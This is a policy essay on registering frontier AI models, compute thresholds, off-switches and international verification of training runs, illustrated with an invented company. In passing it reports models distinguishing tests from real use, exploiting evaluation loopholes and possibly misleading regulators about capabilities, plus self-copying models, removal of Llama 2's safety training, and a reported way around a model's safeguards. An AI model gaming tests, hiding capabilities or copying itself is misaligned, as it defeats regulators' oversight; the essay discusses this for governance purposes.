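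A government can deal with reinforcement learning more easily than with inference-time compute, because it is part of training and a law can count it. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of its compute for the R1 model on this later stage. They worry that developers could keep reusing an old base model and improve its capabilities while barely increasing total compute. In 2025 they saw no sign that this had happened across the industry.

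Thresholds based on training compute don't count the compute used at inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative, not experimental. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that this threatens the whole approach, but noted that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it well without further research.

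Developers do not always get what they expect from a larger training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought its very large GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then broke its pattern of making each GPT model about a hundred times larger than the last, which would have required about 10^27 FLOP of initial training for GPT-5.

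Distillation is a more direct way to stay below the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says this "decouples deployment capabilities from the original training run". If Larkfield distils its model into one with 30 billion parameters, using 2 trillion tokens, the second run takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the first. Erben and colleagues would generally not count the compute used to create reusable synthetic data, partly because an auditor could hardly tell which model had produced the data.

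Fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model a little further, takes even less computation. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, a version of Meta's model that other researchers had trained further. One stage of that training used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original run, and raised the average score from 58.2 to 61.2. Penrow, the invented firm that adapts Larkfield's open weights, would also use relatively little computation. If the law counts only that computation, Penrow's model is far below any threshold. If it also counts Larkfield's, Penrow and every hobbyist who makes a small change to the model are above a 10^25 FLOP threshold from the start.

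A capability threshold would in principle solve all of these problems, since it would apply however a model became dangerous, but it depends on tests that work. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. One of the Beijing red lines forbids systems that consistently mislead designers or regulators about their ability to cross the other four. A model that crossed this line could also score below the registration threshold on every test.

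### Proposals to keep the thresholds useful

Most defenders of compute thresholds want them only as a first filter. In an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is currently the best measure for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny. Despite the criticisms, Ansari also calls the thresholds a useful pre-screen. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites Heim and Koessler among those who favour thresholds if governments design them well, and the researcher Sara Hooker among those who would avoid them, because she considers them a poor proxy for risk. Others would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk. There is also no agreement on the numbers. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from the University of Oxford, it is still unclear which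 thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

A compute filter makes most sense for registration, because a developer whose harmless model is included only has to fill in a form. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because regulators can thoroughly evaluate only a limited number of models, ideally the top 10 to 20. This is a weak reason to keep models off a register, which can hold many more. At the end of 2025, China's national filing list of AI services was more than twice as long as the upper end of the 2028 forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP.

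A government could therefore set a low compute threshold for registration and use tests to decide which models need more than registration. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the competitor that matched Larkfield with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would still have to register, and researchers would have to halve the compute four more times before such a model fell below the threshold. Ord's similar but narrower suggestion would keep a main threshold at 10^26 and add a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference-time compute.

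Governments can also revise the threshold, and under the EU AI Act it should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year. Revision is difficult because more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for efficiency. But Erben and colleagues warn that efficiency experiments at the scale of frontier models are prohibitively expensive, so regulators would have to make the adjustment with little evidence.

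A threshold that moves automatically with the largest training run keeps the number of registered models steady, as the table shows, but it can exempt models that are as dangerous as before. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were a tenth of that, Larkfield's model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would drop out of the register only because another company had trained a model with more compute.

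The remaining proposal is to let a regulator add models individually. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the second route into the EU's strictest category, open to models below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. Adding models individually could work well for a distilled or fine-tuned model already on the market, where anyone can test it. It helps much less with a model used only inside a company. If Larkfield trained such a model with little compute, a capability threshold might still oblige the company to register it, but only Larkfield would know the test results.

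## What a register would show governments and let them do

The Beijing signatories wanted registration to give governments both knowledge of advanced AI ("visibility") and ways to stop dangerous models ("levers"). A government can have either without the other. For example, a land registry shows who owns an unsafe building, but the city needs a separate law to close it.

The statements are too short to explain how a register would serve these purposes, but some signatories also worked on fuller designs. Hadfield, Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly sketched a confidential national register in their 2023 article. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, September 2024) gave a detailed plan, setting out what each entry should contain. Hadfield is one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*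 (Hadfield, 2026) restated the proposal and added a stronger measure.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), the paper in Science by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, devotes only a phrase to registration and more space to listing powers that governments should hold. All four founders of the dialogues are among its co-authors.

None of these is an IDAIS document, and signing in Beijing did not mean endorsing them. The one direct link is that McKernon and colleagues cite the Venice statement, published the same month, when they recommend international dialogues to align countries' reporting requirements.

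### Before training

Larkfield, the invented company, plans to train a model that a government's threshold may be low enough to include. If so, Larkfield would probably register the model before the training run or soon after it starts, because the Beijing clause covers such runs. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues similarly asked regulators to require registration of key information about frontier systems and their data sets "throughout their life cycle", and to monitor the use of supercomputers.

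Registration starts later in the registry designs. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before giving the public access to it. They argue that early in development a company can't yet report test results or the compute it will use for fine-tuning, and would have to fill in forms for many models it never releases. They concede that a model can cause harm before release, for instance if it escapes control during testing or if its weights leak. In the long term they want governments to have insight into models during development, as American regulators do with new drugs before clinical trials.

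Release is a poor trigger for registration if a company mainly uses its best model itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for federal visibility into such internal use and into the automation of AI research. If Larkfield used its new model to write code and design a successor for a year before selling access, the 2024 design would leave the authority with no entry for the model during that year.

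The table applies that design's fields to both dates. The middle column is an adaptation, since McKernon and colleagues proposed an entry only before release.

| Part of the entry | What Larkfield could enter before training | What it would enter before release |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Any changes |
| Size | Planned number of parameters, total and active | Actual numbers, with the total correct to within 10% |
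| Training | Planned compute and number of tokens | Compute including fine-tuning, to within 10%; tokens, to within 5%; kinds of data |
| Design | General type, such as mixture-of-experts | The same, with the number and types of layers |
| Hardware | Capacity of the training cluster | Capacity of the computers that run the model; name of any cloud provider |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | Any changes |
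| Tests | Nothing yet | Kinds of tests, methods and results, including successful attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Access | Plans, if any | Whether users can obtain the weights, data or code, and under what licence |
| Monitoring | Nothing yet | What the company watches after release, and what triggers a response |
| Status | In training | On the market, or later "recalled" |

Under the 2023 proposal, the model and the training data would stay with the company, so officials would have a description of Larkfield's model but could not test it from the register alone. McKernon and colleagues also left out the sources of the training data, at least at first, because companies guard them and could face lawsuits over them. Hadfield included the sources again in 2026.

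Data centre locations, which could help a saboteur, are also left out. Without them, an early entry is hard to check. If Larkfield declares a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, an official has to know where the chips are to find out whether the company runs them for longer than it said. Monitoring large data centres, which the Oxford signatories request separately, would help.

### After testing

Larkfield finishes training, and its testers find that the model can break into 35 of 100 practice networks. Under the 2024 design, the company must report this result, but nobody could have required it to run the test. McKernon and colleagues thought evaluation methods were too immature for a government to prescribe any. A company that ran no tests could therefore leave this part of its entry almost blank and still comply. The Venice statement is stricter on this point than the registry designs because it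 calls for mandatory regular tests.

Developers also have to update a model's entry as the model changes. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group similar versions into a family and submit a full new entry only when a version exceeds the best earlier one by, say, 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name. The developer would also confirm or correct its entries twice a year.

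Suppose Larkfield trains the model further with 5% more compute, and the new version breaks into 45 networks. The increase in compute is too small to require a new entry, but the 29% rise in the score is large enough. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that reliable tests for this part of the rule do not exist yet. If the authority had to rely on compute, it might not learn of the improvement until the next half-yearly update.

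Officials would gain most from comparing entries from several companies. Hadfield and colleagues pointed out that a developer knows its own models but can only guess about its competitors'. If a rival has trained a model much like Larkfield's and reports no hacking tests, an official who has read both entries can ask why. The rival might not have known it had a reason to run them.

Hadfield and colleagues also hoped that registration would reveal companies with something to hide, because those companies would try to avoid it. This is convincing for a model on sale, since anyone can see it exists and look for it in the register, but much less so for a secret training run. Officials would not notice a missing entry unless they had learned of the run some other way, such as from an employee or a data centre's electricity use.

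### Release and the duty of buyers

The 2023 proposal would make it unlawful for companies, individuals and governments to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. The later versions focus on business customers. McKernon and colleagues thought prosecuting every member of the public who used an unregistered chatbot would waste public money, and Hadfield's 2026 version places the duty on commercial purchasers.

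This is modelled on a duty that banks and employers already have. A bank may face penalties if it opens an account for a business without checking that the business is registered, and so may an employer that doesn't check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. A hospital that wanted to buy access to Larkfield's model would check a public page to see whether the model was registered. The rest of the entry would be confidential. The hospital could also look for a digital certificate, like the one behind the padlock in a web browser. McKernon and colleagues propose fining organisations that skip the check, and fining developers a share of their annual turnover if they fail to register.

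No IDAIS statement includes a duty for buyers to check that a model is registered. The closest is the Oxford clause, which on a literal reading makes the hospital register its own use of the model. Checking is much less work for the hospital than registering, and it still gives Larkfield a commercial reason to register, since few businesses would buy a model that could get them fined. But a hospital cannot measure a model's training compute, so if it finds no entry, it can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model was below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues expected developers to settle this by giving large customers guarantees in the contract.

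### When someone finds a danger

Three months after release, outside researchers discover that a short prompt makes Larkfield's model attack the control systems of power stations. An official looks up the model in the register and finds an emergency telephone number, the name of the cloud provider and the company's plan for such incidents. Having this information could save hours. But if Larkfield refuses to withdraw the model, the register alone gives the official no power to force it to.

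To stop the model, the government needs legal power to suspend its use, order a recall, or refuse permission before release. The early designs provide very little of that power. In the 2023 proposal, a developer could lose its registration for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. In the 2024 design, the authority could fine a company for breaking the registry's rules, and the status "recalled" only records that a recall has happened. Larkfield registered on time and described its model honestly, so neither document gives the authority clear grounds to act against it. McKernon and colleagues mention pauses in development and mandatory off-switches only as rules that governments might add later.

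Hadfield went further in 2026, proposing that the authority could suspend a model's registration when it detects a serious enough risk. Because businesses must not use an unregistered model, the suspension would work as an "off-switch". Customers' software might check the model's status with every request. If the authority suspended Larkfield's model at noon, a bank's software would detect this at its next request, and the bank would have to stop using the model or risk a fine, whether or not Larkfield cooperated.

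The switch would not affect Larkfield's own staff, because they buy nothing, and it might not affect private users. To reach either group, the government would need the power to give Larkfield a direct order. The Oxford signatories wanted the "immediate termination" of any system that crossed a red line. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to halt development and deployment in response to worrying capabilities until adequate protections were in place.

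### A shutdown without a register

In June 2026 the US government stopped two commercial models, although it had no register of this kind. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export-control directive, received on 12 June, that suspended access to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported on 30 June that the department had lifted the restrictions after a review.

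Export law already gave the government the power to act, and the order took effect quickly because a single company controlled access to the models. The dispute was about the facts. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It believed that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Officials could have checked its claim about the other models against a register of comparable test results from several companies, perhaps before they sent the letter.

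Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law creating a register could set out such a process, specifying the grounds for suspension, the evidence required and a time limit for review.

### Models that nobody can recall

Suppose instead that Larkfield published the model's weights on the day of release, and people have since downloaded them 200,000 times. The authority suspends the registration and Larkfield takes down the files, but the downloaded copies still work. The developer of a closed model can deny access until it has fixed the problem, but McKernon and colleagues explain that an open model has no single point where access can be cut off.

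It makes sense for the Oxford clause to cover derivatives as well as the original model, because a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour. Researchers showed this by cheaply removing the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 to make BadLlama. Larkfield's entry might describe safeguards that some of the modified versions no longer have.

Under the Oxford rule, the authority could look up Penrow, which adapted the model for medical work, and the hospital that runs Penrow's version. It could warn both on the same day and order them to stop using the model. This would be useful because attackers may exploit a flaw in the model to target careful organisations with sensitive systems. But these organisations are also the easiest to persuade, and the signatories worry most about criminals. A criminal who downloaded the weights would not have registered, so the authority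 could not find that copy in its records.

Publishing a model's weights also conflicts with another request in the same statement. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to be able to shut down a system and "all copies" of it, and to preserve this ability. No government can do this once thousands of strangers have the weights. A government that took the request seriously would have to license publication, deciding beforehand whether a model might ever cross a red line and refusing permission if it might. McKernon and colleagues similarly write that effective regulation must verify the safety of open models before deployment, and to a higher standard, although their register only records how open a model is.

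One argument for open-weight models is that outsiders can examine them for faults, and another is that publication keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. McKernon and colleagues found no consensus among experts on whether open models should face heavier or lighter rules. A workshop in Singapore, summarised by Concordia AI, called the risks of open-weight models an unsolved problem and suggested research on models that resist malicious fine-tuning.

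Hadfield left open whether a business that downloads a model for its own use should have to check the registration. She thought the answer depended on the risks, and that open-weight models were still too small to count as frontier models. The claim about size was already doubtful, because the training compute of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU's threshold.

A model that copied itself to other computers would create the same problem without anyone publishing its weights. The Beijing signatories made this kind of copying their first red line. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, argues that such a system has no central point where anyone can shut it down and no legal person responsible for it. Registering an agent at creation would at least record who made it and what authority they gave it. Courts could then decide who should pay for the damage,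 but only after it had happened.

### Objections and replies

A register of frontier models would be a valuable target for hackers. McKernon and colleagues note that hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office in 2015. They propose collecting less information, describing a model's design only in general terms, and giving access only to approved officials. These measures protect trade secrets fairly well, but they don't settle what to record about test results. If Larkfield reports how testers got past its safeguards, a thief could learn the method from the entry, but leaving it out would tell officials less about the danger. A government might store such details somewhere separate and more secure, and record only the conclusion in the register.

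Another objection, made in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that as large training runs become cheaper, a fixed threshold will eventually cover small companies that lack the means to comply. This is a serious objection to expensive safety duties, but a weaker one to a form on which developers mostly report what they already know. It is stronger against the Oxford clause, which would require every small firm that modifies an open model to register.

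Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid the problem by regulating large developers instead of particular models. The rules could then cover Larkfield's research and internal models as well as the products it sells, and Penrow would have no duties. But the hospital would still need to know which of Larkfield's models the government had suspended. A law could combine the two approaches by applying only to large developers and requiring them to keep a list of their models.

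Larkfield could also move abroad. The duty on buyers works well as long as the company wants customers in the country, because it would have to register to sell to businesses there. The duty does not help if Larkfield publishes its weights from abroad or sells only in other countries. In those cases, a government needs other governments to cooperate.

A company could also stay where it is and not register its model. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, perhaps partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is unclear. That duty covers incidents, which are easier to dispute than the existence of a model. Still, the case suggests that even a well-known developer may not report when the definition is vague, and the registration clauses in the IDAIS statements are very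 vague.

Opponents of licensing have reason to see registration as a step towards it. McKernon and colleagues insist that their register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing among the things it would make possible. The 2023 proposal calls registration a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) includes licences for deployment, and possibly for development, among further measures governments might consider. Hadfield's power to suspend registration would bring it closer to licensing, because a developer would then need a status that the state could withdraw. But Larkfield could still start selling as soon as it had registered, and the government would have to find a reason to stop it. A step towards licensing is a drawback only for those who oppose licensing, and several of the IDAIS signatories openly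 want it for the most capable models.

Officials might still not understand what they receive. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI capabilities reliably, which is partly why they wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe. Hadfield expects the register to help, since its staff would learn by reading entries from every leading company and could later form the core of a regulator. For the same reason, McKernon and colleagues advise governments against handing the work to contractors. They cite the aircraft maker Boeing, which was allowed to certify parts of its own designs before a series of failures and crashes.

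In its first years, while its staff are still learning, the office might file a clear warning without recognising it. McKernon and colleagues also expect companies to describe their designs vaguely, because officials would struggle to tell whether a description was specific enough. But some of the work needs less expertise. A junior official could notice that Larkfield's entry was three months late, or that the company had rented chips for nine weeks but declared only enough compute to occupy them for two.

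## How national registers were meant to lead to global coordination

A national register covers only the developers that one government can regulate. The signatories in Beijing and Venice therefore outlined how registers in many countries could become part of a global system. In Beijing they relied on access to markets to get reluctant states to join, while in Venice they relied mainly on a new international body.

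### The Beijing sequence

The statement IDAIS published in March 2024 describes the plan in only a few sentences. States would register models and training runs at home, and their regulators would adopt "globally aligned requirements" to keep AI systems from crossing the red lines. Access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that a country's regulations met the global standards.

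The auditors would assess each country's rules rather than individual companies' models. If they found the rules in Larkfield's country too weak, other countries would close their markets to AI from there, and Larkfield would lose its foreign customers even if its own model was harmless. The company would then presumably press its government to strengthen the rules.

It is unclear whether a country would need a register to pass. The aligned requirements are meant to prevent systems from crossing red lines, which a register alone cannot do. A country with strict tests and no register might therefore pass, unless the global standards also required registration.

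*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), published two months before the first dialogue, contains the design that most resembles this clause, though there is no public evidence that the signatories took the idea from it. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than firms. Each participating state would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to that country.

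The idea came from aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines, but it can't ground planes itself and leaves that to national regulators. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. In shipping, ports can turn away or detain vessels from states that fall out of compliance.

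### The international body proposed in Venice

Six months after the Beijing statement, the Venice statement from IDAIS proposed an international body, which the earlier statement had lacked. The body would bring together the domestic authorities that states set up for AI incidents, and would ensure that every state adopts minimum measures, including registration, disclosure and tripwires. The authorities would also draw up a joint plan for severe incidents.

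The body would take on more duties "over time". It could set standards for verification methods and use those methods to check whether states enforce their safety rules, in particular the duty to provide a safety case. The text mentions market access again here, as one example of a penalty, but ties it to the safety rules and does not clearly extend it to a state that fails to keep a register.

The two versions of the Venice statement in circulation differ on audits. The archived text gives the body a role in the "development and auditing" of safety regulations, while the version that Gardels reproduced has "eventual auditing". Under the second version, a state could join and set up its register well before anyone inspected it.

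Declarations of training runs come last. The signatories hoped that future methods "may" allow states to verify what other states declare about significant runs. They did not say how large a run must be to count as significant, whether a state declares it before or after training, or who receives the declaration. They also did not mention military projects, which Trager and colleagues deliberately left out because they expected arms control to be slower and harder. If declarations covered only companies, states would still have to guess about each other's military runs, which probably worry them most.

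### Why the scientists began at home

The statements give some of the reasons for starting with national registers. The Beijing statement called for registers "immediately". The Venice statement described domestic authorities as "an initial step" and placed an international regime "in the longer term". It also warned that catastrophic risks could arrive at any time. If the danger may be near, it makes sense to begin with measures each government can take alone.

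Three other reasons are inferences, though the wider literature supports them. One is that a domestic register doesn't need a treaty. Trager and colleagues pointed out that even their certification scheme would not need treaty powers, because states would enforce it through their own trade laws. They noted that the organisation that manages internet domain names and the one that monitors elections in Europe both began without a treaty. The Venice plan keeps only part of this advantage, because it asks the authorities to make commitments to one another.

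Domestic registration also keeps sensitive data within the country. Larkfield would tell its own government about its model's design and security, and foreign officials would see only what that government chose to pass on. Trager and colleagues called national regulators a "firewall" against leaks of such data. They had in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and which some states are thought to have used to learn other countries' technical secrets.

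The last reason is that a state cannot declare a training run it does not know about. If Larkfield has told nobody about its run, its government could sign a false declaration in good faith. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also asked how to tell a company's violation from a state's. They suggested that a government should be expected to notice and report violations on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so that its silence would suggest complicity. Without a register, a government could plausibly say that it did not know about the violation.

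### The Cold War comparison and the "global public good"

The Beijing signatories wrote that coordination between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed on limits despite their rivalry and, according to Baker and colleagues, even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This precedent counters the objection that the United States and China compete too fiercely for any such plan to work. It also suggests that scientists can contribute before governments are ready.

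The nuclear precedent supports the claim that rivals can cooperate, but it doesn't show that they could check each other's AI. Nuclear inspectors had decades to refine their methods. The nuclear powers also shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, whereas Trager and colleagues expected the leading AI states to disagree about monitoring, because each might use it to study the other's companies. Computing power also has far more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, so a large stock of chips is not suspicious in itself.

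In Venice the signatories called AI safety a "global public good". In economics, a public good benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, as clean air does. If one government prevents a dangerous model from escaping control, people in every other country are safer too, so each government has a reason to let others pay for prevention. The signatories used the term to argue that states will do too little about safety if each acts alone, and that they should cooperate on it even while they compete over capabilities.

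The market condition can be seen as a way to discourage free riding. Other states can't stop a state that contributes nothing from benefiting from a safer world, but they can keep its companies out of their markets.

### Who would audit the United States and China?

The IDAIS texts do not name an auditor. The obvious precedent is the IAEA, whose inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, as Trager and colleagues explain. An AI audit that exempted the leading powers in the same way would miss most of the models that worried the signatories.

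Aviation offers a better model, because ICAO audits a state's system of oversight and can do so without knowing how to build a better aircraft. Trager and colleagues wanted to give the states with the most advanced AI industries more say on the board of the proposed international AI organisation, to give them a reason to take part. The IAEA does the same for states with advanced nuclear technology. They left open whether the organisation should belong to the United Nations, be a private non-profit, or be a partnership of governments and companies.

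Auditing a country's registration law would be fairly easy, because inspectors could read the statute, count the staff and confirm that the register exists. Finding out whether the register works would be much harder. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, grades countries on both the content of their laws and the results. To do the same for registration, auditors would have to look for training runs missing from the register, which means examining companies and data centres. They might also want to compare some entries with the companies' own records, but those entries contain the secrets that domestic registration was supposed to protect.

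Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the IAEA's handling of intelligence, with non-disclosure agreements and access limited to a few staff. They admit that states at the frontier would still withhold some information. Washington and Beijing might each accept an audit of their laws but refuse one that checks whether their registers are complete. The auditors could then certify only that both countries had registers.

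### Would the market condition hold?

Trade law is probably not the main obstacle. Trager and colleagues note in a legal appendix that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow restrictions that protect life and health, as long as they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. The rules also have a separate exception for essential security interests. It is debatable whether they cover AI at all. If they do, a restriction might have to pass a necessity test, in which judges would consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

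Trager and colleagues thought well-designed controls would probably comply with WTO rules, partly because those rules favour measures based on international standards. A ban based only on the lack of a register would be harder to defend. Larkfield's government could argue that the importing country should test the model instead, which would restrict trade less and reveal more about the danger.

Even a lawful ban can provoke retaliation. If the United States closed its market to Chinese models after a failed audit, China could find fault with American regulation and ban American models in return. The threat of a ban is also weaker between these two countries than it appears, because the United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. A smaller country that hosts data centres and depends on foreign customers would have much more to lose.

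Some Chinese experts already suspect that safety rules serve American industrial policy. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, who supports AI safety, wrote in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" had become tools of that policy, which shield certain firms and control access to markets. Dong did not discuss the IDAIS clause, but whoever writes the global standards decides who may sell, so the complaint applies directly to the clause.

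To make the penalty more reliable, Trager and colleagues proposed that a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. Punishing a violator normally takes political will, but under this rule it would be automatic, and states would have to act together to avoid it. But if a large market left, the remaining members would have to cut their trade with it or break the rule, and a few departures could cause the arrangement to collapse.

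Like the duty on buyers, the market condition does nothing about a model that a company uses only internally or that a government trains for its army. The Beijing signatories therefore expected too much when they said it would succeed in "effectively preventing development and deployment" of systems that breach the red lines.

### What a declaration would prove

Consider a declaration in which Larkfield's government states that the company trained one model this year, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 chips. Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking such a statement into four parts:

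- whether the run took place as declared;
- whether the model, data and code comply with the agreed rules;
- whether the same data centre did other large work that nobody declared;
- whether there are other data centres that nobody declared.

A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever part the inspectors check least well, so strength in the other three doesn't compensate.

The declared run would use the chips for about nine weeks. In the other 43 weeks of the year, they could complete nearly five more runs of the same size, so an accurate declaration could still omit most of what the data centre did.

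Undeclared sites are a harder problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite estimates by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, about sixty times as many as Larkfield used. Large data centres are usually visible in satellite images, but small ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, they see "only the compute that actors choose to show".

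The amount of compute needed for training still offers some protection, since a hidden site with a thousand chips would need almost three years to repeat Larkfield's run. This protection weakens as training becomes more efficient. Once researchers have cut the necessary compute to a quarter, the same site would finish in under nine months.

An unverified declaration still has some value because it commits a government to a specific claim. If an employee later reveals a second, undeclared run, other states can show that the government lied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 overview, similarly proposes methods intended to make it difficult to lie without getting caught. But it assumes that some states would spend billions of dollars on evading detection, and a signed form alone would do little to deter them.

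### Methods for checking a declared training run

Even within their own countries, governments rarely check these figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, Britain, and the United States under its revoked order had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had set up an independent technical way to confirm them. A state that passed such figures to other states would be vouching for numbers it had not checked.

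Researchers have proposed several kinds of checks, and the table shows how the main ones apply to Larkfield's run. It draws on the assessments by Ansari and by Baker and colleagues, and on a June 2026 design for recording network traffic.

| Method | What it could show about the run | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and electricity records | How many chips Larkfield used, and for how long | Usable now, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
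| Rerunning part of the training | That the declared code and data produce the declared model | Needs a computer that both sides trust, and better ways to detect faked code and data |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years to spread widely |
| Recording network traffic | That the data sent in and out match the declared work | Published design |
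| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of other runs or sites | Usable now, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

Current chips count operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults. Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because software can access them. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity has been right 95% of the time when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its work. Overall, Ansari found that the methods most useful for a treaty were the least mature.

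To allow reruns, Larkfield would save versions of the model at different points in training. Inspectors would pick a short stretch of training, repeat it from one saved version with the declared data, and see whether the result matched the next saved version. They could then use power measurements to check that the declared work accounted for all the computing the chips had done.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for checking a data centre's traffic. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world calculates a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The company keeps the data and inspectors receive only the hashes, so the inspectors learn no secrets. They later pick records at random, and the company has to send the original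 data to a secure facility for checking.

Inspectors can therefore detect false records by checking only a sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are in total.

Cankaya and colleagues concentrated on traffic from models that customers use, so Larkfield could still train a second model in secret, although it would struggle to get that model out of the building. Inspectors also learn nothing from the device about a data centre where nobody has installed one.

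Human inspection is more direct and more intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that developers could give inspectors all the code for training on monitored computers, and that inspectors would also review the data. Inspectors would learn a great deal about a declared run, including much that Larkfield would not want a foreign inspector to see. Baker and colleagues hope that secure hardware will let inspectors run tests without reading the model or the data. The British government's AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break into current hardware.

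Export controls may provide practice in verification sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported chips are by measuring how quickly they respond to trusted servers at known locations. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Inspectors could later use the same method to confirm that chips are where a state has declared them to be.

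### Registers first or an agreement first

Some researchers would put the agreement before the declarations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban training above one threshold and require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for training above a lower one. Koopmanschap and Barten list these thresholds as 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, so Larkfield's run would be 36 times the limit. The treaty's technical body would share information about declared runs with both governments so that each could make its own checks.

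Under a treaty that limits training runs, a declaration shows whether a state is keeping to the limit. Under the Venice plan, a state might declare its runs without having agreed to any limit. An honest state would then reveal the size and timing of its leading projects to a rival that could leave its own most important run undeclared.

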